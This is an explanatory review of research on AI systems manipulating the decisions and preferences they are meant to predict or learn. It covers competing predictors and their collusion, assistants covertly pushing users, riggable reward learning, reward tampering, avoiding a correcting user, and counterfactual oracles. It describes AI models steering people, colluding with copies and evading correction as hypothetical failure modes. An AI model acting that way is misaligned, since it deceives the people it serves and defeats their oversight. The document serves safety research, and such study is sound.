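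Asking for a forecast for each action removes the forecasts' influence only if the actions are specific enough. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. A predictor can say that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, and so influence them to order something cheap there. Listing every dish solves this but can make the list enormous. The principal can then split the list in half, ask what will happen if it continues the search in each half, drop the less promising half and repeat. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 actions. The predictors can work out that the search will end at the best action in whichever half the principal keeps, so an honest forecast for a half is a forecast for its best action. One comparison is enough if another predictor first forecasts which action the principal will choose, and the principal compares that action with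 all the others together.

### Is zero-sum scoring the only solution?

The 2024 version of Hudson's paper states that if a symmetric scoring rule and decision rule are quasi-strictly proper, the scoring rule must be zero-sum. (*Symmetric* means that the rules treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike.) This is too strong as worded, because quasi-strict propriety applies only in equilibrium. A principal could change the payments for some combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium without losing the property. The theorem also needs the condition that, whichever action the principal takes, each predictor does strictly best by honestly forecasting its outcome. The 2025 version builds this condition into the definition and also lets the principal add to each predictor's score any amount that depends only on the others' forecasts.

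Symmetry is also a restriction. As Oesterheld and Conitzer propose, a principal with two advisers can give one shares in the project in return for a recommendation. The principal can then pay the other according to an ordinary accuracy score for forecasting the result of the recommended action. The second adviser can't affect the decision, and the first gains only if the project goes well. Unlike zero-sum scoring, this arrangement works even if the advisers have different information.

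Its drawback is that the principal must put a number on how good the outcome was. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify their utility in general, and that an outcome may change what the principal values or its ability to report honestly. Under zero-sum scoring, the principal only has to say which forecast it prefers, though this is also hard when each forecast covers many possible outcomes.

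### When there is only one forecast

If the principal can't list its possible responses, it can still make predictors compete over a single forecast of the outcome. Suppose the first predictor publicly announces p, which makes the true probability f(p). The second sees p, works out f(p) and secretly reports it. Under the quadratic penalty, the first predictor's expected score is −(p − f(p))². The highest possible score is zero, which it gets only at a fixed point, where p = f(p).

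In the earlier bank example, a single AI did best by announcing that a run was certain, which made the true probability 0.946. With a rival, it would lose about 0.003 by making that announcement and nothing by announcing any of the three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. It is indifferent between these, so competition removes its reason to cause a run but gives it no reason to avoid one.

The equilibrium at 0.6 depends on the order of play. It disappears if both predictors report in secret and the principal then tosses a coin to decide which forecast to publish. If one predictor reports 0.7 and the principal publishes that forecast, the true probability becomes 0.718, which is much closer to 0.7 than to the rival's 0.6. On average, the predictor gains about 0.002 by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6.

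### Training models to compete

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly generated neural network set the true probability of each outcome given the action and the context. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences combined the forecasts optimistically and was more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility. Hudson trained the models on the log score and let the training signal account for the forecast's effect on the principal's choice, so that training would reward manipulation.

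In one zero-sum variant, called *exact*, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other variant used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Each forecast was trained against the other, which stayed fixed. A third set of models had no competitor.

The models without a rival became the most accurate about the actions the principal actually took, because they steered the principal towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the principal away from it, and the model then had little incentive to correct that forecast. Under both zero-sum variants, accuracy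 and utility kept rising.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Dropout competition removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the standard fix, which blocks the training signal from running through the principal's choice. The exact variant performed about the same as the standard fix, as it should, since a model that always ties with its copy gets no training signal from the choice of action. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate version an incentive to get an action chosen. The dropout variant's lead was statistically significant over the standard fix but not over the exact variant.

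The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score, added predictors or first trained the models on historical data. They show that competition works in a world built to reward simple manipulation. A developer who could block the training signal would get much of the same benefit without a competing predictor. Competition helps more where that isn't possible, such as when a system plans its forecasts for their effects or when developers select a system for its overall score.

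### Choosing what to forecast

A forecast of everything that might happen would be too long to read, and a short one may leave out what matters. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends the method to this problem. In the paper's example, a company decides whether to replace its software. It values the outcomes "exceeds target", "meets target", "minor failure" and "major failure" at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

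| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.60 |
| New software | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 7.45 |

The company should keep the old software. Merging the two successes into one category wouldn't change that. But if the forecast also merges the two failures, and the company treats merged outcomes as equally likely, the new software appears better, by 7.75 to 7.40.

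No scoring rule can get a single predictor to choose the right categories in every case. Because sometimes no detail matters, the rule must give the crudest description the highest score, but then the predictor will give that description even when details do matter. Hudson and colleagues add a second predictor, which may split the first one's categories further. Both have an incentive to use few categories, but if a split changes the principal's decision, the second predictor gets a large bonus and the first is penalized. The first therefore proposes the shortest list of categories for which no further split would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues prove that this can run alongside zero-sum scoring, so that the principal also gets an honest forecast over those categories.

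In one experiment, a model learned to reveal just enough of a handwritten digit for a judge to recognise it. After training, it revealed about 35 pixels on average, and the judge was right more than 98% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 for tests that would show a weaker model which of two programs was better. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Prompts that told the model to act as if it were playing the second-opinion game led to fewer tests and better judgements than the ordinary prompts the researchers tried. Six of eight open models trained on the game's rewards came to use fewer tests, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

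These experiments test whether models can pick out relevant details, not whether competition stops them from steering a decision. They also use the same model for all the competing predictors, which guarantees the shared information that the theory assumes.

### When a rival knows less

Like zero-sum scoring, a decision market pays each expert its own score minus someone else's. In a decision market, this subtraction encourages steering because the expert is correcting a forecast it knows to be wrong. Zero-sum scoring has the same fault if one predictor has more information than its rival.

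Suppose both predictors know that treatment X works for 70% of patients. Treatment Y works for 60%, which the first predictor knows, but the second believes the figure is 30%. If both report what they believe, the principal chooses X and each predictor expects a score of zero. If the first predictor claims 71% for Y, the principal chooses Y. Under the quadratic rule, the first predictor then expects to gain 0.3² − 0.11², or about 0.078, and the treatment works for 60% of patients instead of 70%.

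In this example, lying helps a predictor only if its rival's error about Y is larger than the gap between the treatments. If the rival had put Y at 52%, the lie would have left the predictor worse off. Predictors with nearly equal knowledge can therefore still protect the principal from large mistakes, even if they leave room for small ones.

Private information also makes it hard to say what an honest forecast is. An optimistic principal tends to choose an action when some predictor has good news about it. A predictor without that news should expect the action, if chosen, to do better than its own evidence suggests, so it scores best by reporting a figure higher than its own belief.

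Hudson looked for a version of the scheme that works when predictors have private information and didn't find one. In a comment on the project's Manifund fundraising page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, Hudson judged that a solution probably doesn't exist without unrealistic further assumptions. The dropout experiment gives only limited reassurance because its two versions differ at random, so neither has advance information about which actions it will forecast better than the other.

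The predictors could share what they know over several rounds of forecasts before the principal scores them, but they would have reasons to mislead one another. *Sequential Binary Hypothesis Testing with Competing Agents under Information Asymmetry* (2025) studies agents who report their beliefs to each other while competing to work out which of two hypotheses is true. The best policy is to randomly mix truthful and inverted reports, which delays the other agent. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (2026) models players who pull a shared quantity towards opposite targets. Private signals give each player a reason to influence the other's beliefs. Pooling the signals makes both better off, and the gain is about ten times as large as when the players share a target. Neither model involves zero-sum scoring, but both suggest that the principal should give the predictors the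 same information rather than rely on them to share it. Wang and Pfeiffer's proxy forecasts are another option for experts with private signals, if the principal has a suitable signal of its own.

### Copies of one model

The easiest way to give two predictors the same information is to use two copies of one model. The proof then depends on how each copy reasons about the other. In an equilibrium, a predictor treats its rival's report as fixed and calculates what it would gain by changing its own. A copy that reasons this way has a strict incentive to forecast the chosen action honestly.

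A copy might instead reason that the other copy will make the same report it does. It would then expect a score of zero whatever it reported. Zero-sum scoring would give it no reason either to lie or to be honest, so even a slight preference about what the principal does could decide its forecast. Training each copy against a fixed version of the other rewards treating the other's report as fixed, but the trained model may not keep reasoning that way in new situations.

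Predictors can also collude. Their scores always add up to zero, so they can't increase their total by cooperating. But if both want the principal to choose ordinary care for some other reason, they can tell the same lie about extra care and still score zero each. The only deterrent is that either could gain 0.5625 by betraying the other, and copies may have good reason to trust each other.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that AI systems might be able to make credible commitments by sharing parts of their code or reasoning. It asks what "independence" between AI models has to mean for methods that rely on it. This question is difficult for zero-sum scoring, which needs predictors that know the same things but don't act together. The agenda also lists as an open problem what a principal should reward when a forecast changes the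 outcome, and cites Hudson's paper as earlier work.

### Surprising the rival

Zero-sum scoring cancels the gain from a change that all the predictors foresee. But a predictor that can also act on the world can gain from a change that its rivals do not expect.

Suppose two assistants forecast that a user will prefer plan A with probability 0.6. One of them secretly pushes plan A, which raises the probability to 0.95, and changes its forecast to match. Under the quadratic rule, it expects to outscore the other by 0.35², or about 0.12. An assistant can also gain by making the user harder to predict. If both expect a probability of 0.95 and one secretly persuades the user until the probability is 0.5, it expects to outscore the other by 0.45², or about 0.20, even though the user is now as unpredictable as possible. Competition therefore rewards an assistant for changing the user in ways the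 other doesn't expect, instead of for making the user more predictable.

If the rival anticipates the push, the gain disappears. But each assistant then has a reason to look for influence that the other won't foresee, and the principal would have to monitor both. Zero-sum scoring is therefore much better suited to a model that only outputs forecasts than to an assistant that also talks to the person whose choice it predicts.

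## When is a process for learning a reward function safe from manipulation?

An assistant that talks to the person whose choice it predicts usually also acts on the preferences it learns, and its reward then depends on what it concludes the person wants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation, in which an AI learns its reward function while maximising it and so can gain reward by steering people's feedback.

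A small extra ability can be enough to create this incentive. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a secret password. The bot can't change who knows the password if it can only check passwords or ask for them. But if it can send users any message, it earns more by telling them the password while nominally asking for it.

### Learning as a map from histories

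In each of n rounds, the AI takes an action and then observes something. The full record of actions and observations is a *complete history*, h. A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history. A *learning process*, ρ, takes a complete history and gives each candidate reward function a probability, P(R | h, ρ). This definition is deliberately loose enough to include both careful inference and an AI that writes down a goal and then reads it back.

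The AI has a policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions, and a prior ξ, which gives its initial beliefs about the environment μ. It chooses the policy that maximises

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

The history appears twice after the first sum. It determines how well the AI did by each reward function and which reward function counts. The AI can therefore raise its total by performing better or by producing a history that selects a reward function that gives it a higher score. The increase from the second method is the satisfaction gain. In Armstrong's post *Reward function learning: the learning process*, for example, a robot cooks two pizzas and then pushes a lever that makes cooking its goal. Pushing the lever produces no food and only makes the robot's earlier cooking count toward its goal.

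Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a learning process might meet. Write e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R for the average of the candidate reward functions after history h. A process is *unriggable* if, from every partial history h_m, the expected value

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Ordinary Bayesian belief has the same property, known as conservation of expected evidence. Someone who expects to become more confident of a claim tomorrow should already be more confident today.

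A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the AI merely finds them out. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

In an uninfluenceable process, the history affects only the AI's beliefs about which environment it is in. The average of those beliefs over the histories the AI might see equals its current beliefs, whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable.

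### A child asks its parents

A child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, and it can ask one parent. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child would get a reward of 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function. The learning process is always "adopt the answer you get", and only the child's beliefs about its parents change.

| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
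|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

In the top row, the child learns nothing by asking, because it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. In the bottom row, the parents' agreement is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either parent.

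No rule η fits the middle row, although the row looks just as safe. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", η would have to give both banking and medicine probability 1, which is impossible. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of banking and may be in this world, so η must give banking probability 1 here. The same reasoning applies to medicine if the father says "doctor".

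Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested an analogy with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient. An unriggable one is like a treatment that has no effect on average, though it may help some patients and harm others. In the middle row, the child's choice of parent changes its career in half of the possible worlds, but the changes cancel out.

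### An unriggable process that the AI can reverse

Effects that cancel on average can still be worth exploiting. Suppose an AI is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side and its goal. After heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the AI can choose to swap the goals but not the sides.

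With or without the swap, the AI has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, it plays one side and is rewarded when the other side wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI makes the swap.

In terms of the condition set at the start, V(x) is higher when x is the swap. Unriggability keeps the average reward function constant, but it doesn't stop the AI from changing which reward function goes with which situation.

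### How close the two conditions are

Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined over a larger set of environments, with the same probability of each observation and the same average reward function after every history. Since the AI maximises an average, its best behaviour is the same under both processes.

In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong imagines a ghost that has already decided on the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. Either parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", just as in the middle row of the table. But the ghost's decision now determines the answer whichever parent the child asks, so the process is uninfluenceable.

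The two versions behave differently when the child gets extra information. Suppose it finds the mother's diary and becomes 90% sure that she would say "banker", while the father is still equally likely to give either answer. Asking her is now worth 9.1 and asking him is worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. Finding the ghost's diary would not make the process riggable, because it would change what the child expects from both parents equally. Armstrong concludes that a process which is unriggable but influenceable is unstable, because it depends on a coincidence in the AI's beliefs that new facts will usually disturb.

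The theorem also shows that uninfluenceability, the stronger condition, guarantees little about behaviour. A ghost can make the chess example uninfluenceable too. The ghost decides in advance whether the AI will be rewarded for a white win or a black win, watches whether the AI makes the swap, and then makes the coin land so that the reward is the one it chose. The AI's observations have the same probabilities as before. The AI can no longer affect its goal, and the swap changes only which side it plays, but it still makes the swap and loses on purpose.

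Without a ghost, the equivalent process may need strange reward functions. For the child, Armstrong and colleagues keep the four original worlds and write R_B and R_D for the banker and doctor functions. Where both parents would say "banker", the reward function becomes 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D. Where both would say "doctor", it is 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B, and where they disagree it is the average of R_B and R_D. If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in a world where both parents would say "banker" or in one where they disagree, and the reward functions for those worlds average to R_B, as required. But a child that knew both parents favoured banking would have a reason to score badly on the doctor function.

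### Giving up reward under every candidate

A riggable learning process can lead an AI to choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every reward function it is considering. Take the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because it would then get 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker function, compared with 1 under the doctor function after asking the father. Yet asking the father is better under both functions. The banker function gives 10 for asking the father and 9 for asking the mother, while the doctor function gives 1 and 0.

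Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process can be relabelled so that the best policy does. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others in a way that preserves weighted averages, without changing the rule by which histories select among them. Subtracting 1 from the reward for asking the mother is one such relabelling.

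In a riggable process, some pair of actions leads to different average reward functions. The proof uses this difference to construct new candidate reward functions, each of which gives 1 less reward after the manipulative action than after the alternative. They are also chosen so that the average function produced by the manipulative action gives a reward of 1 after that action, while the average function produced by the alternative gives 0 after the alternative. The AI takes the manipulative action to get the reward of 1, even though every candidate function gives that action less reward than the alternative.

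The theorem concerns the structure of the learning process, so a particular riggable process may be harmless with its actual reward functions. A developer would need to know those functions in advance to rely on this, but the system is supposed to be learning them.

### Runs in a small gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a four-by-three grid. Money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, is one square north of the agent's starting point, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function, is one square south. The father is one square west of the start and the mother is two squares east. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent assigns each reward function a probability of one half until it enters a parent's square and hears that parent's answer.

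The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears. The comparison agent's goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her. Armstrong and colleagues build this goal from what the process would have concluded under a default policy of going straight to her. They judge both agents by her answer, which they treat as correct. They trained the agents by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the rewards of the best policies.

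| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its true reward | Comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
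| The parents agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer, but the banker reward function counts in full only once she has given it. So the agent spends four extra turns getting an answer it can already predict. Going straight north would be better under both reward functions, so this is a sacrifice with certainty, and it arises without any special relabelling.

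In the second row, the agent instead avoids asking a question because it can predict the answer. As long as it asks nobody, half of its reward comes from the banker function, so it values the money at 5. Under the doctor function, which both parents would endorse, it has achieved nothing and incurred the penalty for one turn.

In the third row the process is unriggable, and the agent asks the father because he is nearer. It does as well as it expects when the parents agree, but when they disagree it pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45. This gap depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. If they had decided the father was right, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 and the comparison agent would have pursued the wrong career. The failures in the first two rows don't depend on that choice.

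These are toy problems, and arithmetic gives the best policies without any training. The runs add evidence that a simple learning method finds them.

### A fixed target can still be the wrong one

A process can be uninfluenceable because it never learns anything. Armstrong notes in *Reward function learning* that "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is also uninfluenceable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's summary of the 2020 paper, gives a less obvious case, in which an AI may ask two guards whether people prefer cake or death, and one guard always lies while the other always tells the truth.

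If the AI immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, it is learning a fact about the world, though it may end up giving death to people who wanted cake. A more careful AI first works out which guard is truthful, and adopts that guard's answer only once it is sure. This process is riggable, even though it sounds like better learning. If death is easier to provide and the truthful guard is likely to say "cake", the AI can avoid becoming sure, or take control of the guard before asking.

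A reader's comment on the same summary raises a more serious problem. Suppose the reward function is fixed from the outset and measures how much the human teacher smiles. Nothing the AI does can change this function, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the AI still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Uninfluenceability removes the gain from changing *which* reward function the AI adopts. If that function depends on someone's mental state, the AI can still gain by altering that state.

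### Does a Bayesian learner have any reason to manipulate?

Many researchers would build a preference learner in a way that seems to avoid rigging altogether. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. In the cooperative version, now usually called an *assistance game*, the person and the AI share a reward function that the AI is initially uncertain about. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that these games remove the incentive to deceive because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward function, not on what the person says about it.

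In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that such an AI could still manipulate people. If it assumed that people are perfectly rational, it could force someone to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor objected in the comments.

Christiano argues that a Bayesian learner normally treats preferences as fixed before its first action, and treats what people say as evidence about them. Such a learner has no motive for manipulation, even if its model is badly wrong. For example, an AI convinced that people always report their preferences correctly also believes that it can't change those reports, so it has no reason to try. "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior," Christiano wrote. The behaviour would appear only if a designer directly specified how the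 AI should update on what it sees, or let the preferences depend on the AI's actions.

In Taylor's example, an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, so that a dose is worth 5 to them, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, so that a dose is worth −5. It expects the person to report their taste correctly 80% of the time, with or without a dose. Giving heroin therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and yields no extra information, so the AI doesn't give it.

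Taylor also described a badly behaved system that uses one model to predict what people will say and another to interpret it. Suppose the predictive model correctly forecasts that anyone who receives heroin will say they like it. The interpretive model still treats that statement as 80% reliable, so it raises the probability that the person likes heroin from 40% to about 73%. The system then calculates an expected value of about 2.3 for a dose and administers it. Armstrong denied having this system in mind, and Taylor knew of nobody who had recommended it as a way to learn human values.

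A system of this kind could still arise through training. In the discussion under *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described an "estimator" that infers preferences by a fixed rule and an "actor" that maximises the estimator's output. Shah agreed that the actor would learn to rig the estimator. In an assistance game, a single system both infers preferences and acts on them, and its best policy can't rig its own learning. RLHF separates the two roles, and the chatbot can exploit this if the developer keeps retraining the rating model on feedback from the chatbot's users.

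Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a unified Bayesian system can reach the same result without one part of it tricking another. Suppose the system has data showing that people normally refuse heroin when asked, but ask for more after receiving it. If it also assumes that people know their own reward function, it must find one that explains both behaviors. One candidate is that people like heroin if someone forces it on them first, in which case the system would force it on them. Shah accepted that assuming human rationality is probably unsafe, but considered this a failure of the prior, not rigging.

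By the end they agreed that an AI can't rig its learning about something beyond its influence, and that this leaves open how to learn preferences well. Armstrong added that a process can look Bayesian and still be riggable. For example, "Start with even odds on cake and death, and update on what the programmer says" has a prior and an update rule, but the AI can influence the programmer.

The remaining disagreement is about whether there is a fixed fact to learn. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that behaviour doesn't reveal preferences without further assumptions about how people fall short of rationality. Taylor similarly argued that a person who likes apples may behave exactly like one who doesn't like them but eats them irrationally.

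Armstrong goes further and holds that people partly form their preferences by answering questions about them. When an AI asks someone what they want, both learn about the person's preferences, and the person also forms new ones. Armstrong sees no clean way to separate these effects. If that is right, the preferences depend on the AI's actions, which is one of the two conditions under which Christiano agreed that an AI could gain from manipulation. A designer can still build an AI that assumes preferences are fixed and so has no incentive to change them. But its model of people would then be wrong, and it could change their preferences without representing the change.

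Recent work on assistance games still assumes a fixed target. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who repeatedly act to maximise a common reward function, where only the person can see the relevant state of the world. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person already acts well. The person is still learning to maximise an underlying reward function, which the AI tries to infer. This allows for human error but not for preferences that form during the conversation.

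### The price of a process that people can correct

Armstrong and colleagues admit that requiring unriggability has a large drawback. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI's actions affect which modifications they make. Designers of an unriggable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the AI can't satisfy in some unintended way. A developer who discovers a mistake in those definitions after deployment would want to correct it, but unriggability tends to rule out such corrections.

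They suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and revise. The child's case shows what "almost" could mean. The two careers differ by 9 in reward, so if the mother is 5 percentage points more likely than the father to say "banker", asking her is worth 0.45 more. The child would give up as much as 0.45 in reward to ask her instead. Slight rigging therefore leads to only slightly bad behaviour, as long as the stakes are also small. If the careers differed by 9,000, the same 5 points would be worth 450.

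## Can an AI be rewarded for what people would have wanted without it?

Armstrong and colleagues also give a recipe for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which they introduce with the example of an envelope. If an AI must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot change that function. If it must maximise whatever function the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write one itself. Suppose instead that it must maximise the function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the AI on. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there, so writing it brings it no reward.

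In the recipe, the designer picks a default policy π. For each possible environment μ, the goal is what the original learning process would have concluded if the AI had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The AI's own policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so its actions can't change the goal. In the gridworld, the comparison agent went straight to the mother by default. If it had instead tossed a coin to choose between the parents, the goal would have been an even mix of the banker and doctor functions whenever the parents disagreed.

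For the assistant that can push plan A, a natural default is the neutral presentation, after which the user prefers A with probability 0.6. Suppose the principal could reward the assistant for delivering the plan the user would have preferred after the neutral presentation. An assistant that knew this preference would expect a reward of 6.4 whether or not it pushed A. If it were instead rewarded for forecasting the preference, its expected log score would be −0.673 either way. The highest expected reward V(x) would then be the same for every x, so both the satisfaction gain and the predictability gain would disappear. But after a push, nobody can observe what the user would have preferred without it, so the principal has to rely on an experiment or an estimate.

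### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses an experiment to determine the reward for an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. The paper's *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only when nobody sees its answer. With a small probability ε, an *erasure* hides the answer, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

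If F is the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule, the oracle's expected reward is

ε × E[S(F, o) | erasure].

Nobody reads o when an erasure happens, so o can't affect F in that case, and the best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. The probability ε multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change which answer is best. In theory, the oracle does best by being honest even if the principal almost never scores it.

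Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For that company, only a public forecast of 10.5, the fixed point, would have been accurate. An investor might want that number, but a principal who wants to know what would happen without the AI needs the forecast of 6.

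The time it takes to learn is one practical limit on how rarely the principal can score the oracle. Suppose a website wants to know what share of its users would choose plan A without advice, and the true figure is 60%. Getting the standard error down to 5 percentage points takes 0.6 × 0.4/0.05² = 96 scored cases. If the site erases answers less often, it waits longer for those 96 cases but hides the same number of answers in total.

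The other limit is any interest the oracle has in what readers do. Suppose it gets some outside benefit whenever people read a false answer that is 0.15 away from the truth. The quadratic penalty lowers its reward for that answer by 0.15² = 0.0225, but only in an erasure, which happens with probability ε. The oracle therefore does better by lying if the benefit exceeds 0.0225 × ε/(1 − ε).

| Chance of an erasure | Questions needed for 96 scored cases | Outside benefit above which the lie pays |
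|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 960 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 9,600 | 0.00023 |
| 0.001 | 96,000 | 0.000023 |

The weather forecaster with a kickback of 0.04 would stay honest only if the mayor hid at least 64% of the forecasts. Dividing the score by ε, as a decision market divides by the probability of the action, would restore the full expected penalty for lying, but it would also make each individual penalty a hundred times larger when ε is 0.01.

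The principal can ask many questions in a single erasure, but a machine must be able to check each answer against a source chosen in advance. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must still test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has read the forecast. The principal also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could predict this, and would then forecast what happens once people read the second oracle's answer.

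A website could apply the method to preferences by hiding the assistant from a random share of users and letting them choose alone. Those users would have to be people the assistant had never influenced, because someone it persuaded last week would still be influenced this week, even with the assistant hidden.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model of the world that the AI uses to choose its answer, so no real answers are hidden. The principal doesn't have to run the experiment, but also loses the real erasures that would show whether the model is right.

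### Cutting the path in a diagram

Where experiments are too costly, a designer can try to change what the reward depends on. The arrow diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, called *causal influence diagrams*, show whether a change of this kind works. Their diagram of a recommender system has these arrows:

- posts shown → clicks
- posts shown → the user's later opinions → clicks
- the user's original opinions → the user's later opinions
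- the user's original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts shown

The system decides which posts to show, and its reward is clicks. It has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its reward would change when only that variable was set to the value a different decision would have given it. For example, when the assistant pushes plan A, its expected reward is 9.55. That would fall to 6.4 if only the user's preference changed, to what it would have been after a neutral presentation, so the assistant has an incentive to control the preference.

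The user's original opinions affect clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the posts, so the recommender has no incentive to control them. The user's later opinions, however, lie on a path from the posts to the clicks. To remove that path, Everitt and colleagues replace actual clicks with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still chooses posts that the user would originally have liked.

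If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path means there may be an incentive, but the diagram doesn't show whether there is one in a particular case or how strong it is. The conclusion that there is no incentive holds only if the diagram includes every arrow that exists in reality. For example, if the preference model learns from users who have already read earlier posts, those posts influence the model, and this reopens the path even if the diagram omits the arrow.

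*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies such diagrams to AIs that can interfere with their own reward function. In the paper's example, an AI pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the AI passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The grid also contains two switches that change the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1.

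| What the AI maximises | What its best policy does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it receives | Sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by its present function, allowing for later changes to that function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward by its present function, planning as if that function will never change | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
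| Reward by the function that would exist if it had gone to the user and stayed there | Collects diamonds |

The last row is the envelope recipe again. Its diagram has two copies of the world, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under a safe default policy. The reward is calculated by applying the reward function from the second copy to the state of the world in the first. The AI has to predict how the user would have responded under the default policy, and it can learn to do this only if users respond the same way in both copies.

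The guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the AI's own actions, carries no information about how the world works, and scores states of the world without regard to later versions of itself. The first assumption fails if, for example, people can read the AI's reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate with the AI.

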